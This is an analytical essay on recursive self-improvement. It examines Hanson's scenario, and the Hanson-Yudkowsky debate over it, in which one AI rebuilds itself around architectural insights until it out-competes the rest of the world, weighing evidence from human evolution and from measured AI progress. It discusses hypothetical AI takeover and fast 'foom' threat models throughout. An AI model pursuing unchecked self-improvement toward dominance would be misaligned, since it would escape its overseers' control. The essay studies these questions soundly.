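# Recursive self-improvement through architectural insights: could one AI out-learn the rest of the world?

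## The scenario and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence improves its own ability, or that of a successor it designs, to make further improvements. Writers on AI have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly because it could allow a machine of modest ability to surpass humans and perhaps every other machine. In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson described one way this could happen. An AI built on a powerful insight into how to think finds the next such insight, rebuilds itself to use it, and repeats the process until it learns more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson considered this quite unlikely and described it in order to argue against it, after a long dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought something close to it would probably happen.

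### Architecture, content and recursion

The scenario rests on a distinction between architecture and content. *Architecture* is the general design by which a mind or an AI system learns and thinks, and *content* is the specific knowledge and skills it holds. Someone who learns Portuguese gains content, but no amount of study can change the way human memory takes in languages, which is part of the architecture. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrated the difference with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that lays down memories. Genes hold a limited amount of information about how to wire the hippocampus, which then encodes a lifetime of memories. Architecture is therefore bounded while content is open-ended. This makes architecture a tempting place to intervene, because a better version of a fairly small design would improve everything the system learned afterwards.

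The line between architecture and content is blurry in practice. In an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson granted that one could fill a head with things that made it vastly more powerful. He would call most of those things content where Yudkowsky might call them architecture, and he thought an architecture of a million little pieces was more or less content anyway. Their underlying disagreement is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones.

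An *architectural insight* is a discovery about thinking in general that a system can use only if it is built or rebuilt to embody it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "insight". In 2008, Yudkowsky defined insights as knowledge that greatly reduces the effort needed to solve a wide range of problems, and gave calculus as an example. Calculus is not an architectural insight, because a student can learn it with the brain they already have.

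Yudkowsky illustrated recursion the same year with an AI given two different tasks. Writing a chess program leaves the AI itself unchanged. But if it writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and its own workings use the old one, it can swap in the new one and start the next job with a better memory. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use an older classification that separates self-modification from weak and strong recursive self-improvement. Some programs, such as certain computer viruses, alter their own code without getting better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. The strong kind, which Hanson's scenario requires, raises the capacity to improve, and Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached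 it.

### From Good to the Jane Street debate

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in two stages. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for what it did. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than it ever had before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

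The passage people usually cite came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

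The middle step of Good's argument, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, is true almost by definition. But the premises don't establish that an intelligence explosion would follow, because they don't specify how much better each machine would be than its designer or how long it would take to produce. The 1965 passage also doesn't specify how many of these machines there would be. In 1962, Good thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations, and he expected the first American and Russian machines to meet at a summit and decide to join up.

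Good began with a machine already beyond any human, but Yudkowsky wanted to start with a less intelligent one. In *Re: AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to a higher level of intelligence, then uses the new intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or is clever enough to create nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules). By 2001 his default case was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent, and he advised anyone designing for safety to assume the climb would take weeks or hours. The idea already included Hanson's loop and his lone machine, but it still lacked an account of the competition.

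That came in 2008, when the two men argued from June to December on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that help improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Although Engelbart understood what few others did, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need, besides a few key insights, thousands of small ones that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

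He then listed factors that let one competitor pull ahead of the rest, such as quality that depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that hold a leader back, such as information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity," the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Scientific discoveries help people make further discoveries but leave the human brain as it was, whereas a fully self-improving AI would have no part that stayed fixed.

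Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson put his "win" in inverted commas and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. The result is no guide to the question, because both men lost votes and the total fell from 85 to 65.

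### Hanson's statement of the scenario

In the same post, Hanson said the key issue in the disagreement was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. His scenario runs as follows.

1. Many powerful insights into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics, remain undiscovered.
2. Each of them works only in a mind restructured to take advantage of it. Ordinary humans could not use them.
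3. AI research reaches a pivotal level of development. One team discovers a powerful insight and builds an AI whose architecture embodies it.
4. This AI searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, even though those teams share their results.
5. It finds another powerful insight, restructures itself to use it, and goes on in this way until it is fantastically good at thinking in general.
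6. It out-competes everyone else at learning the vast stock of specific knowledge that is useful in the world. It started with almost none. After a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together.

The need to restructure matters because people could otherwise adopt an architectural insight by reading about it, and the world's researchers would catch up as soon as the news got out. In the scenario, only other AIs can catch up, and only after someone rebuilds them. The AI also has to beat the other AI teams at finding insights, and beat everybody at acquiring content, including the people and firms who learn things by doing them. One could accept that the AI would beat the other teams and still doubt that it would beat the world.

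Hanson added in parentheses that if the first insight were "super-powerful," the AI might jump to the top level in one step. This version needs no search for further insights and no repeated rebuilding, so doubts about whether the loop would keep going don't apply, but it depends entirely on one discovery. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this at Jane Street. Hanson maintained that the scenario required many powerful insights within easy reach, while Yudkowsky thought that "you just need one or two." Hanson asked whether a single insight could really let a box in a basement that hardly knew anything outcompete the entire rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had built up content over millions of years, and then humans came along with a new architecture that could generate it vastly faster.

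Hanson also set aside the advantages of silicon over biological tissue and the fact that a program, unlike a brain, can modify its own code. He did not dispute these advantages, but every competing AI team has them, so they cannot explain why one team beats the others. At the debate, Yudkowsky picked up a laptop that ran at about two billion cycles a second, against roughly two hundred for a brain, and observed that at a million times human speed a subjective year would take thirty-one seconds. Hanson answered that lots of people have those machines in their basements. He granted that such machines might make the whole economy grow much faster.

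This seems right, though hardware still matters. In 2008 Yudkowsky contrasted the hominid brain, which took around five million years to grow fivefold, with an AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Anyone can rent computers, but if only one team has a design that turns extra computers into better thinking, renting more of them makes that team's advantage much larger.

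### How close it comes to Yudkowsky's view

Hanson described this scenario in order to reject it. Yudkowsky had offered six reasons, mostly to do with human minds, for thinking that very powerful insights remain to be found. Hanson answered each of them and concluded that superintelligences will exist but will owe their abilities mainly to content and computing resources, with architectural innovations adding a little. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's own statement that at some point AI will probably undergo a fast, local increase in capability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades," and end up far smarter than anything else around. He called this "foom." Hanson's version deserves some suspicion because it comes from an opponent, but it matches Yudkowsky's on the speed and the single winner.

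The mechanism matches less well. Yudkowsky described several routes in December 2008. In the one he called the major nightmare scenario, programmers with at best a partial understanding of intelligence create a mind that is dumber than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, only then works out how intelligence operates, and after that enters the really fast phase of self-improvement. The AI therefore reaches the great insight late, whereas in Hanson's scenario the team has a powerful one at the start. Yudkowsky also described a route in which programmers with strong insight build a self-modifying mind directly. This is closer to Hanson's scenario, but every change to the mind has to be provably safe, and Yudkowsky expected that precision to slow it down.

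Yudkowsky also did not think that insight alone drove the growth. He counted sudden gains in hardware and chains of discoveries in which each makes another possible, and he expected that feeding all of this back into the AI's own design would produce either almost no progress or an explosion. Hanson's earlier summary, from November 2008, was wrong in a different way. It didn't mention insights, and it said the machine would win simply because it could rewrite itself and therefore grow faster. Yudkowsky later called the idea of a primitive AI that fooms into a sophisticated one just one entry in his bestiary, "albeit a major one."

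Hanson and Yudkowsky also measured the outcome differently. Hanson's AI knows more than everyone else, while Yudkowsky's can quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the AI picking up much of its content by reading the internet, so starting out ignorant would not be much of a handicap.

If large architectural insights turn out to be rare, Hanson's scenario fails, but an AI might still take off through hardware and a long run of small improvements. Hanson loosened the details of his scenario over time. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from his book *The Age of Em* in which a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in software architecture, and the team and its AI pull ahead together. The 2011 version is still the most useful one to test because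 Hanson wrote down nearly every assumption.

### What the scenario needs

The scenario has six conditions, and the repeated version requires all of them. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about one in four. But they are surely not independent, because an insight big enough to make an AI a much better researcher would probably also make it a much better learner. The one-step version doesn't require the second and fourth conditions, but it needs a much stronger form of the first.

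1. **Large architectural insights remain to be found.** They also have to be general. Hanson, in *How Different AGI Software*, compared the range of mental tasks that matter to an economy with the abilities found in a nation, as opposed to a firm. A trick that helped only with the game of Go would not be enough.
2. **An AI can find them, and can do so better than all the rival teams together.** Being better than any one team is not sufficient, since the others share what they learn.
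3. **Someone can rebuild the system around an insight quickly.** In the repeated version the AI does this itself, over and over. If each rebuilding took a year, a takeover in weeks would be out of the question, however good the insights were.
4. **The improvements keep coming.** Each round has to leave the AI enough better at finding insights to make up for the next one being harder to find.
5. **Better thinking turns into knowledge.** The AI must get from almost no content to more than the rest of the world has, including whatever people can find out only by trial in the physical world.
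6. **The lead holds.** Rivals must fail to copy the insight, or copy it too late. Great speed would help, but the lead could in principle survive without it. The comments under Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) turned to a foom that took two years, which might give the world time to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered Hanson that it would still be a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for that long was difficult but hardly unheard of.

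## Evidence from human minds that large insights remain

The scenario's first condition is that large architectural insights remain undiscovered. The evidence for this must be indirect, because nobody can inspect an idea that nobody has had. Some of Yudkowsky's six reasons, which Hanson answered in *Debating Yudkowsky*, bear only on whether a mind better than a human one is possible, and Hanson never denied that it is. The scenario also requires that a large insight into the design of minds exists and that AI researchers have not yet found it.

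### The common factor in mental abilities

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the single factor that explains most of this correlation general intelligence. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that a mind can be good at thinking in general, not just at particular tasks. In his debate with Hanson at Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that the firm would slip in the rankings if it hired people thirty IQ points lower and taught them the same jobs. He said that thirty points is nothing compared with what new brain areas could do.

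Hanson replied that the correlation could have several causes. People who are clever in one way may have children with people who are clever in another. Abilities at different tasks may reinforce one another. Or brains may differ in some general resource that every task uses, such as their chemistry. None of these explanations requires people with high IQs to have an architectural feature that others lack.

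Yudkowsky's own account of human genetics supports Hanson here. Suppose a mechanism in the brain needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so natural selection can't assemble complex machinery unless nearly everyone already has most of the parts. Yudkowsky concluded that all healthy people have the same machinery. If so, differences in IQ come from small variations in a common design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds that brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and that the mathematician John von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the normal size. This is decent evidence that minds can get much better with the architecture held fixed, so it is hardly evidence of a missing insight.

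The broader idea of a general ability has held up better. In the transcripts of his 2021 online discussions with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky recalls telling Hanson that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex," which suggested that one set of mental tools could serve many purposes. Hanson had expected AI systems to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than Yudkowsky had expected. Ngo agreed that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson. But GPT-3's general ability came from training a simple design on a great deal of text, so it doesn't show how much a new design would add.

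### Errors in reasoning

Yudkowsky's second reason was that people think badly in specific, repeatable ways. His favourite example was the Wason selection task, which uses cards with a number on one side and a letter on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number has a vowel on its back. They should choose the even numbers and the consonants, since only an even number paired with a consonant would break the rule, but most people get this wrong. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it significant that a brain with about a hundred trillion processing elements fails such a puzzle, though he admitted that his low opinion of the brain's design was an impression from long acquaintance with the field and that no single study established it.

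Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much biases hurt people in the choices they typically face. He expected cheaper computing to let future minds be more reliable, but he didn't think that counted as an architectural insight.

The gains could still be large. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate, suggested in a comment on the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky that a lower error rate per step might help disproportionately in work that needs long chains of reasoning, such as engineering or strategy. For example, if errors are independent and nobody catches them, a reasoner who errs on one step in a hundred completes a thousand steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to one in a thousand raises the chance to 37 per cent.

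Human errors show that a better mind is possible. But one known remedy is to use more computation for checking, which every competing team can do. To support Hanson's scenario, the errors would have to come from a flaw that only a new architecture could fix, and the Wason task is not evidence of such a flaw.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees is the best of the six reasons. Humans dominate chimpanzees, yet the two species have very similar brains. Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that they have almost exactly the same brain areas, some of them larger in humans, and that five million years of separate evolution was too short for major new machinery. A fairly small change therefore had enormous effects. He compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90 per cent of the digits right doesn't get you 90 per cent of the person. Four chimpanzees together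 have about as much brain tissue as one human but can't compete with a human, so the amount of tissue isn't enough to explain the difference.

Hanson agreed that something had changed, but he thought the important change was culture. Chimpanzees learn a little from one another, though not enough for discoveries to build up. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for what they learned. In his account, culture brings only minor benefits until it crosses a threshold, after which each generation adds to the knowledge of the last and the brain needs no further big improvement. The threshold also explains the lopsided outcome. Latecomers to farming and industry could copy the pioneers or trade with them, whereas chimpanzees could do neither with humans.

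Hanson also argued that whatever first set humans apart sped up growth in the number of people the land could support, but did not immediately raise that number. Farming and industry worked the same way, and he inferred that all three were mainly improvements in how innovations spread. This inference is indirect and concerns a period that left few traces, but it fits a cultural explanation better than a sudden jump in individual brainpower.

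At the debate, Hanson asked: if one change let humans accumulate culture, how many more changes like it are there? He asked whether Yudkowsky had in mind some "metaculture" that machines would accumulate and people could not. He imagined giving some humans a better brain architecture and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because of everything it had already built up.

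In 2013 Yudkowsky built a small model of the threshold at which individuals begin to pass on what they learn. In this model, a thousand individuals who pass on 1 per cent of what they learn could beat a hundred million who pass on nothing, because only the thousand accumulate knowledge. But a thousand who pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent. On these assumptions, the first step over the threshold yields most of the benefit, and a later mind that communicates perfectly gains nothing comparable.

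He replied that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought huge gains, which would be odd if all the benefit came from the first step. He also doubted that so young a species was already 99 per cent of the way over the threshold, rather than 10 or 0.03 per cent. Software could copy a skilled mind thousands of times and transfer whole skills between the copies, which no human culture can do. In a 2021 comment, Shulman similarly mentioned new forms of "super-culture" unavailable to humans. This answers Hanson's question but gives a lone AI little advantage, since every team with a working AI could do the same.

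### What the growth of the brain implies

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also cites the fossil record as evidence that human intelligence depended on better mental algorithms. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong selection pressure. He argues that if scaling up the brain of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have taken much less time to do it. He concludes that most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic.

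The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and evolution should divide energy so that an extra unit adds as much to survival and reproduction in the brain as in, say, the immune system. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If further thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go to other organs. But hominid brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

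That inference is sound but incomplete, because culture could have had the same effect. When there is more to learn from others, a bigger brain is more useful, even with unchanged algorithms. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from fossils. The time argument has a similar gap. Evolution may have been slow because, before culture, the benefits of a larger brain didn't outweigh the energy it used, and not because the right algorithms were hard to find.

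Yudkowsky also used population genetics to argue that improvements to the mind did not become much harder as hominids grew cleverer. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3 per cent advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is about 875 generations. With an advantage a thousand times smaller, the time would be about 875,000 generations, or more than 17 million years if a generation lasts twenty years. Human evolution took far less time than that, so individual mutations must have continued to give a reasonable advantage.

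This value is reproductive, though, and a slight mental advantage can bring a disproportionate reproductive reward. Yudkowsky himself mentioned sexual selection, in which everyone competes for the partner who seems even slightly smarter. A slight mental advantage doesn't bring this extra reward to an AI working on a technical problem.

Yudkowsky read the growth in hominid brain size over time as steady or slightly accelerating. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, a 2026 paper mostly about other matters, instead describes two large increases in brain size relative to the body, a little over two million years ago and about 300,000 years ago, with very little change in between. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's reading, because relative and absolute brain size can change differently, but it makes the fossil record weaker evidence for steady growth. Even on his reading,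 the record shows that improvements were available to hominids, but not how many are still available to an AI.

### The 2021 exchange

Ngo once found the argument from the human rise fairly compelling. In the written case he prepared for Yudkowsky, he used the same facts to argue the opposite. Because human and chimpanzee brains are similar and the two lineages split recently, he thought a major change in the underlying algorithms was unlikely. His alternative explanation, given in Ngo and Yudkowsky, is that humans have bigger brains, grow up in a rich culture, and have many small adaptations of motivation and attention that help them learn from it, such as an infant's interest in language and mimicry. He thinks chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence that evolution did not adapt to the skills humans find useful.

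Tests on young children fit this account. Toddlers do about as well as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and causes, but far better at learning from others. The comparison somewhat favors the chimpanzees, since a toddler's brain has years of development ahead of it.

Ngo extended an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for technology. When there was almost no culture, being good at learning from it brought little advantage. AI developers train language models on human culture from the beginning, so Ngo expected no later jump from this source. If he is right, the human rise depended on a change that AI systems no longer need to make.

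Yudkowsky objected that this was the wrong lesson to draw. As Ngo and Yudkowsky record it, he thought human history looks complicated, with a threshold in it, because people know the details, while the future of AI looks smooth because nobody knows them yet. He thought people should expect "some weird thresholds" in AI's future too. He also pointed out that engineers can run more AI systems, which they can't do with brains. Ngo replied that it was difficult to make a neural network use more computation after training. That has since become much easier for all the leading developers, not just one.

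Ngo had a better reply about thresholds in general. He argued that culture came as a shock because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from. AI systems are arriving in a world full of people who can do whatever the machines can't, which should smooth out the systems' effects. One system's ability could still jump suddenly, but its competitors would be people and machines working together rather than the equivalent of chimpanzees.

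In a reply to an earlier post by Ngo, *continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader says the disagreement depends on whether a few simple changes to a chimpanzee could make it much better at accumulating culture. If not, humans crossed a sharp line, and a similar line might lie ahead of AI. If so, evolution didn't produce those changes because it was selecting for other things, and AI developers should be less likely to miss such changes because they constantly look for simple and powerful ones. Nobody has run the experiment on chimpanzees, so the answer has to come from comparing brains.

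### Larger brains or different ones

Biologists now find few differences of kind between the visible parts of human brains and those of other primates. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a 2024 review, reports that other primates also have Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which human language relies on, and that these areas seem to matter for their communication too. Some of the novelties it describes, such as certain cell types in the cortex, distinguish primates from rodents, so they can't by themselves explain why humans surpassed other primates.

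*Emerging brain organoids*, a 2025 review, treats the human brain as an enlarged primate brain about three times as big as a chimpanzee's, which is somewhat below Yudkowsky's figure. It describes how Otani and colleagues grew cortical tissue from the stem cells of humans and three other primates. The cells that produce neurons kept multiplying about twice as long in the human tissue as in the rhesus monkey tissue. A longer growing period is a simple way to get a bigger brain from much the same plan.

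Brains with the same parts can still be wired differently. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, a 2025 study, criticises comparisons based on size or the number of neurons because neither measure explains behaviour. It recommends looking for what is unique to humans in the connections between areas, which help to predict what each area is for. A brain that looks, part for part, like a scaled-up chimpanzee's could therefore have an important change in design.

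On balance, this evidence favours scale plus a set of modest adaptations, with some uncertainty about the wiring. That makes it hard to use the rise of humans as proof that a powerful architectural insight exists. A small change in wiring could still be a large insight if it made culture possible. But that insight would already be at work in every human brain, and AI systems trained on language get many of its benefits indirectly. The chimpanzee comparison shows that minds can cross thresholds with huge consequences, but not that another threshold lies ahead, let alone that a single architectural idea would carry an AI across it.

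### Why chimpanzees can't do science

Yudkowsky treated chimpanzees' failure at science as a separate reason to think large insights remain. His example was Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee), who as an infant picked up much of what researchers were trying to teach his mother. Yudkowsky said Kanzi's abilities were remarkable for an ape but did not extend to science.

Hanson blamed temperament for much of this. People have domesticated very few animal species, and most others won't take orders even when they can understand them. A chimpanzee might do a task well for hours and then smash everything the following week. He added that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, and nobody thinks they lack a special piece of architecture. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said only that many laboratory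 jobs don't require much intelligence. His argument explains why chimpanzees aren't laboratory assistants, but not why they could never make discoveries.

Ngo later gave a bolder answer, predicting that chimpanzees with human-like motivation, raised in a human culture, could do many kinds of manual work. He also claimed that a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be better at science than humans if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as real chimpanzees are to surviving in a forest. The evidence is thin. Ngo found the results from Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, moderately impressive, but he noted that there had been only a handful of such experiments, probably with a bias towards positive findings. Yudkowsky had trouble picturing a specialised chimpanzee that made progress in new areas of science.

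More importantly for AI, Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted that evolution has hardly optimised human brains for science. Asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ fell by thirty points, Yudkowsky said it might never get significantly beyond its present point. Ngo thought it would be a surprising coincidence for humanity to sit so close to the limit. Yudkowsky's explanation, in the record of their discussion, was that the first species to manage science will naturally be one that can only just do it, since a less intelligent species would otherwise have got there earlier. This is a good argument that far better scientists are possible, and it applies equally whether they would come from a new architecture, more computing power, or training aimed at science.

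### The late arrival of science

People had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they developed modern science, which produced rapid progress in one field after another. Yudkowsky saw the experimental method as a "core trick." Chemists and biologists could both use it instead of inventing their own versions, and specialised techniques followed quickly once people had the general one. He thought farming developed in a similar way, with the idea of growing plants coming before skill with particular crops.

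Hanson replied that science is a community that needs enough people, communication and activity to keep going. He thought people had probably tried similar things many times on too small a scale. Either way, science required no change in the brain's architecture.

People overlooked science, a powerful general method, for a very long time, so Yudkowsky is right that such methods can exist unnoticed. But ordinary people can learn science, so it counts as content, like calculus. If an AI discovered the next equivalent of the experimental method, everyone else might be using it within a few years.

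Yudkowsky could still appeal to biology. He has cited claims that human genes changed faster after farming began, and suggestions that natural selection among British merchants and shopkeepers helped cause the Industrial Revolution. If brains were changing too, Hanson's division between culture and architecture would be less clean. But such changes would have been gradual, and in 2021 Yudkowsky called this a more gradualist line of thinking. In the same conversation, he said that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, which sounds much more like Hanson's community than a feature of the brain.

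### What AI researchers work on

Yudkowsky's last reason was that researchers who aimed at artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, concentrated on architecture and shared little content. He compared AI projects to species, which exchange genes only among their own members. Researchers might borrow a published software library, but they mostly wrote their own code and made little use of the knowledge that other projects had put into their systems.

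Hanson thought the popularity of architecture revealed little about where the gains were. Most AI researchers were collecting and applying small insights, and the group pursuing general intelligence was small. Universities also discouraged the large teams needed to combine a lot of content, because small improvements to a big project are hard to publish. Work on architecture might be popular because it is easier to publish.

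After reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and Judea Pearl's work on probability and causation, Yudkowsky estimated that people needed about ten more insights as large as Pearl's to understand the brain's intelligence, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He acknowledged that this was more an intuition than a conclusion from experiments, but it is his only argument in the debate that is directly about how much remains undiscovered.

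Later events weakened the sixth reason. By 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that developers had obtained powerful abilities by running simple methods on thousands of specialised chips, without recursive self-improvement. In the conversation recorded by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said he had focused on an interesting way for AI to advance and missed a more boring one. He kept the older argument, which he said had always been about how a sufficiently capable AI would go further, not how AI would reach human-level generality. He still doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would be enough and said he had specific ideas about what was missing. He declined to describe them because, he said, a correct description would help people build dangerous systems. That may be responsible, but it means outsiders can check only the record of what has improved AI.

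## How large the insights in AI have been so far

Researchers have been improving AI for decades, and they can now estimate roughly how much some of the improvements contributed. These estimates can help show how lumpy the field is. A field is lumpy if one or two ideas account for most of its progress, however many refinements surround them. In a conversation reported by Bergal (2019), Hanson said this matters because if AI research is no lumpier than other academic work, people should have plenty of warning before anything dramatic happens. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too slow, but he could still be right about lumpiness.

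### Ways to measure lumpiness

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that if a field's progress comes in larger lumps, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He expected recent machine learning to look much like most other fields. A commenter objected that a lump that starts small could still grow into the largest ever. The few self-reinforcing improvements seen so far have all been weak, and it isn't clear how many weak ones it would take to rule out a strong one. Citations also measure popularity, so a paper may collect thousands because it offers a handy data set. They miss the tricks that companies never publish, which may include their most valuable ones.

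A more direct method is to measure how much training compute an idea saves. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 20, the new one gives a fivefold gain. Successive gains multiply, so they should be compared on a logarithmic scale. Within a total gain of 700-fold, an idea that gives a *k*-fold gain accounts for a share of ln *k* / ln 700. A single 3-fold insight would account for about 17 per cent of the progress, a 10-fold insight for 35 per cent and a 50-fold insight for 60 per cent. Thirty-six successive gains of 20 per cent, none of them a big idea, would also multiply to about 700.

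*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure of 700. This is the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. Matching GPT-2 means reaching the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The figure appears in a footnote, expressed as training time and without a source, so it is better as an illustration than as a precise measurement. It also leaves out the biggest candidate for a large insight, the transformer design that nearly all language models now use, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

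### Hanson's case for small steps

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare, three of which concern the history of innovation and of AI. He began with the literature on economic and technical innovation. By his account, it shows that most value comes from many small innovations, while innovations with a wider scope are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones. Intelligence has an extremely wide scope, covering basically all mental tasks, so one idea that improved all of it would be very unusual.

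Hanson named no particular studies. One well-known result, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that steady growth takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is equally consistent with people using up the easy small improvements and with large ideas becoming scarcer, because it concerns total progress and not how unevenly ideas contribute to it. Hanson's claim also leaves room for rare, very large innovations. If small innovations supplied 60 per cent of the value in a field, a single large one could supply the other 40. The literature is a reason to expect any given idea to be small, but measurements from AI itself are a better guide to whether there are exceptions.

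Hanson also reported lore among older AI researchers that new architectural concepts are almost always rearrangements of old ones. This is hard to check, and even if true it may not help his case much, because a rearrangement can still bring a large gain. The transformer is built around attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh how relevant each word is to every other. Earlier networks already used attention alongside other machinery, and the transformer's designers got a very large gain by keeping attention and dropping much of the rest.

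The remaining argument is that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Hanson's examples in 2011 were Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Peter Norvig's observation that masses of data beat elegant theories. He thought new architecture deserved only a little of the credit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the compute used to train them grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for a little over 60 per cent of the combined gain. Hanson was therefore right that compute mattered most, but better methods still accounted for nearly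 40 per cent. Cheaper hardware also explains only part of the growth in compute. Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would give only about a 32-fold gain in ten years, so most of the extra compute must have come from developers spending far more money.

Training data may have played a larger part in a smaller case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) examines nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this drop might combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the machines and 8-fold from better training data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for a quarter of the drop and data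 for a third. These figures are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training such models. If they are roughly right, they fit Hanson's broader view that content matters more than architecture.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

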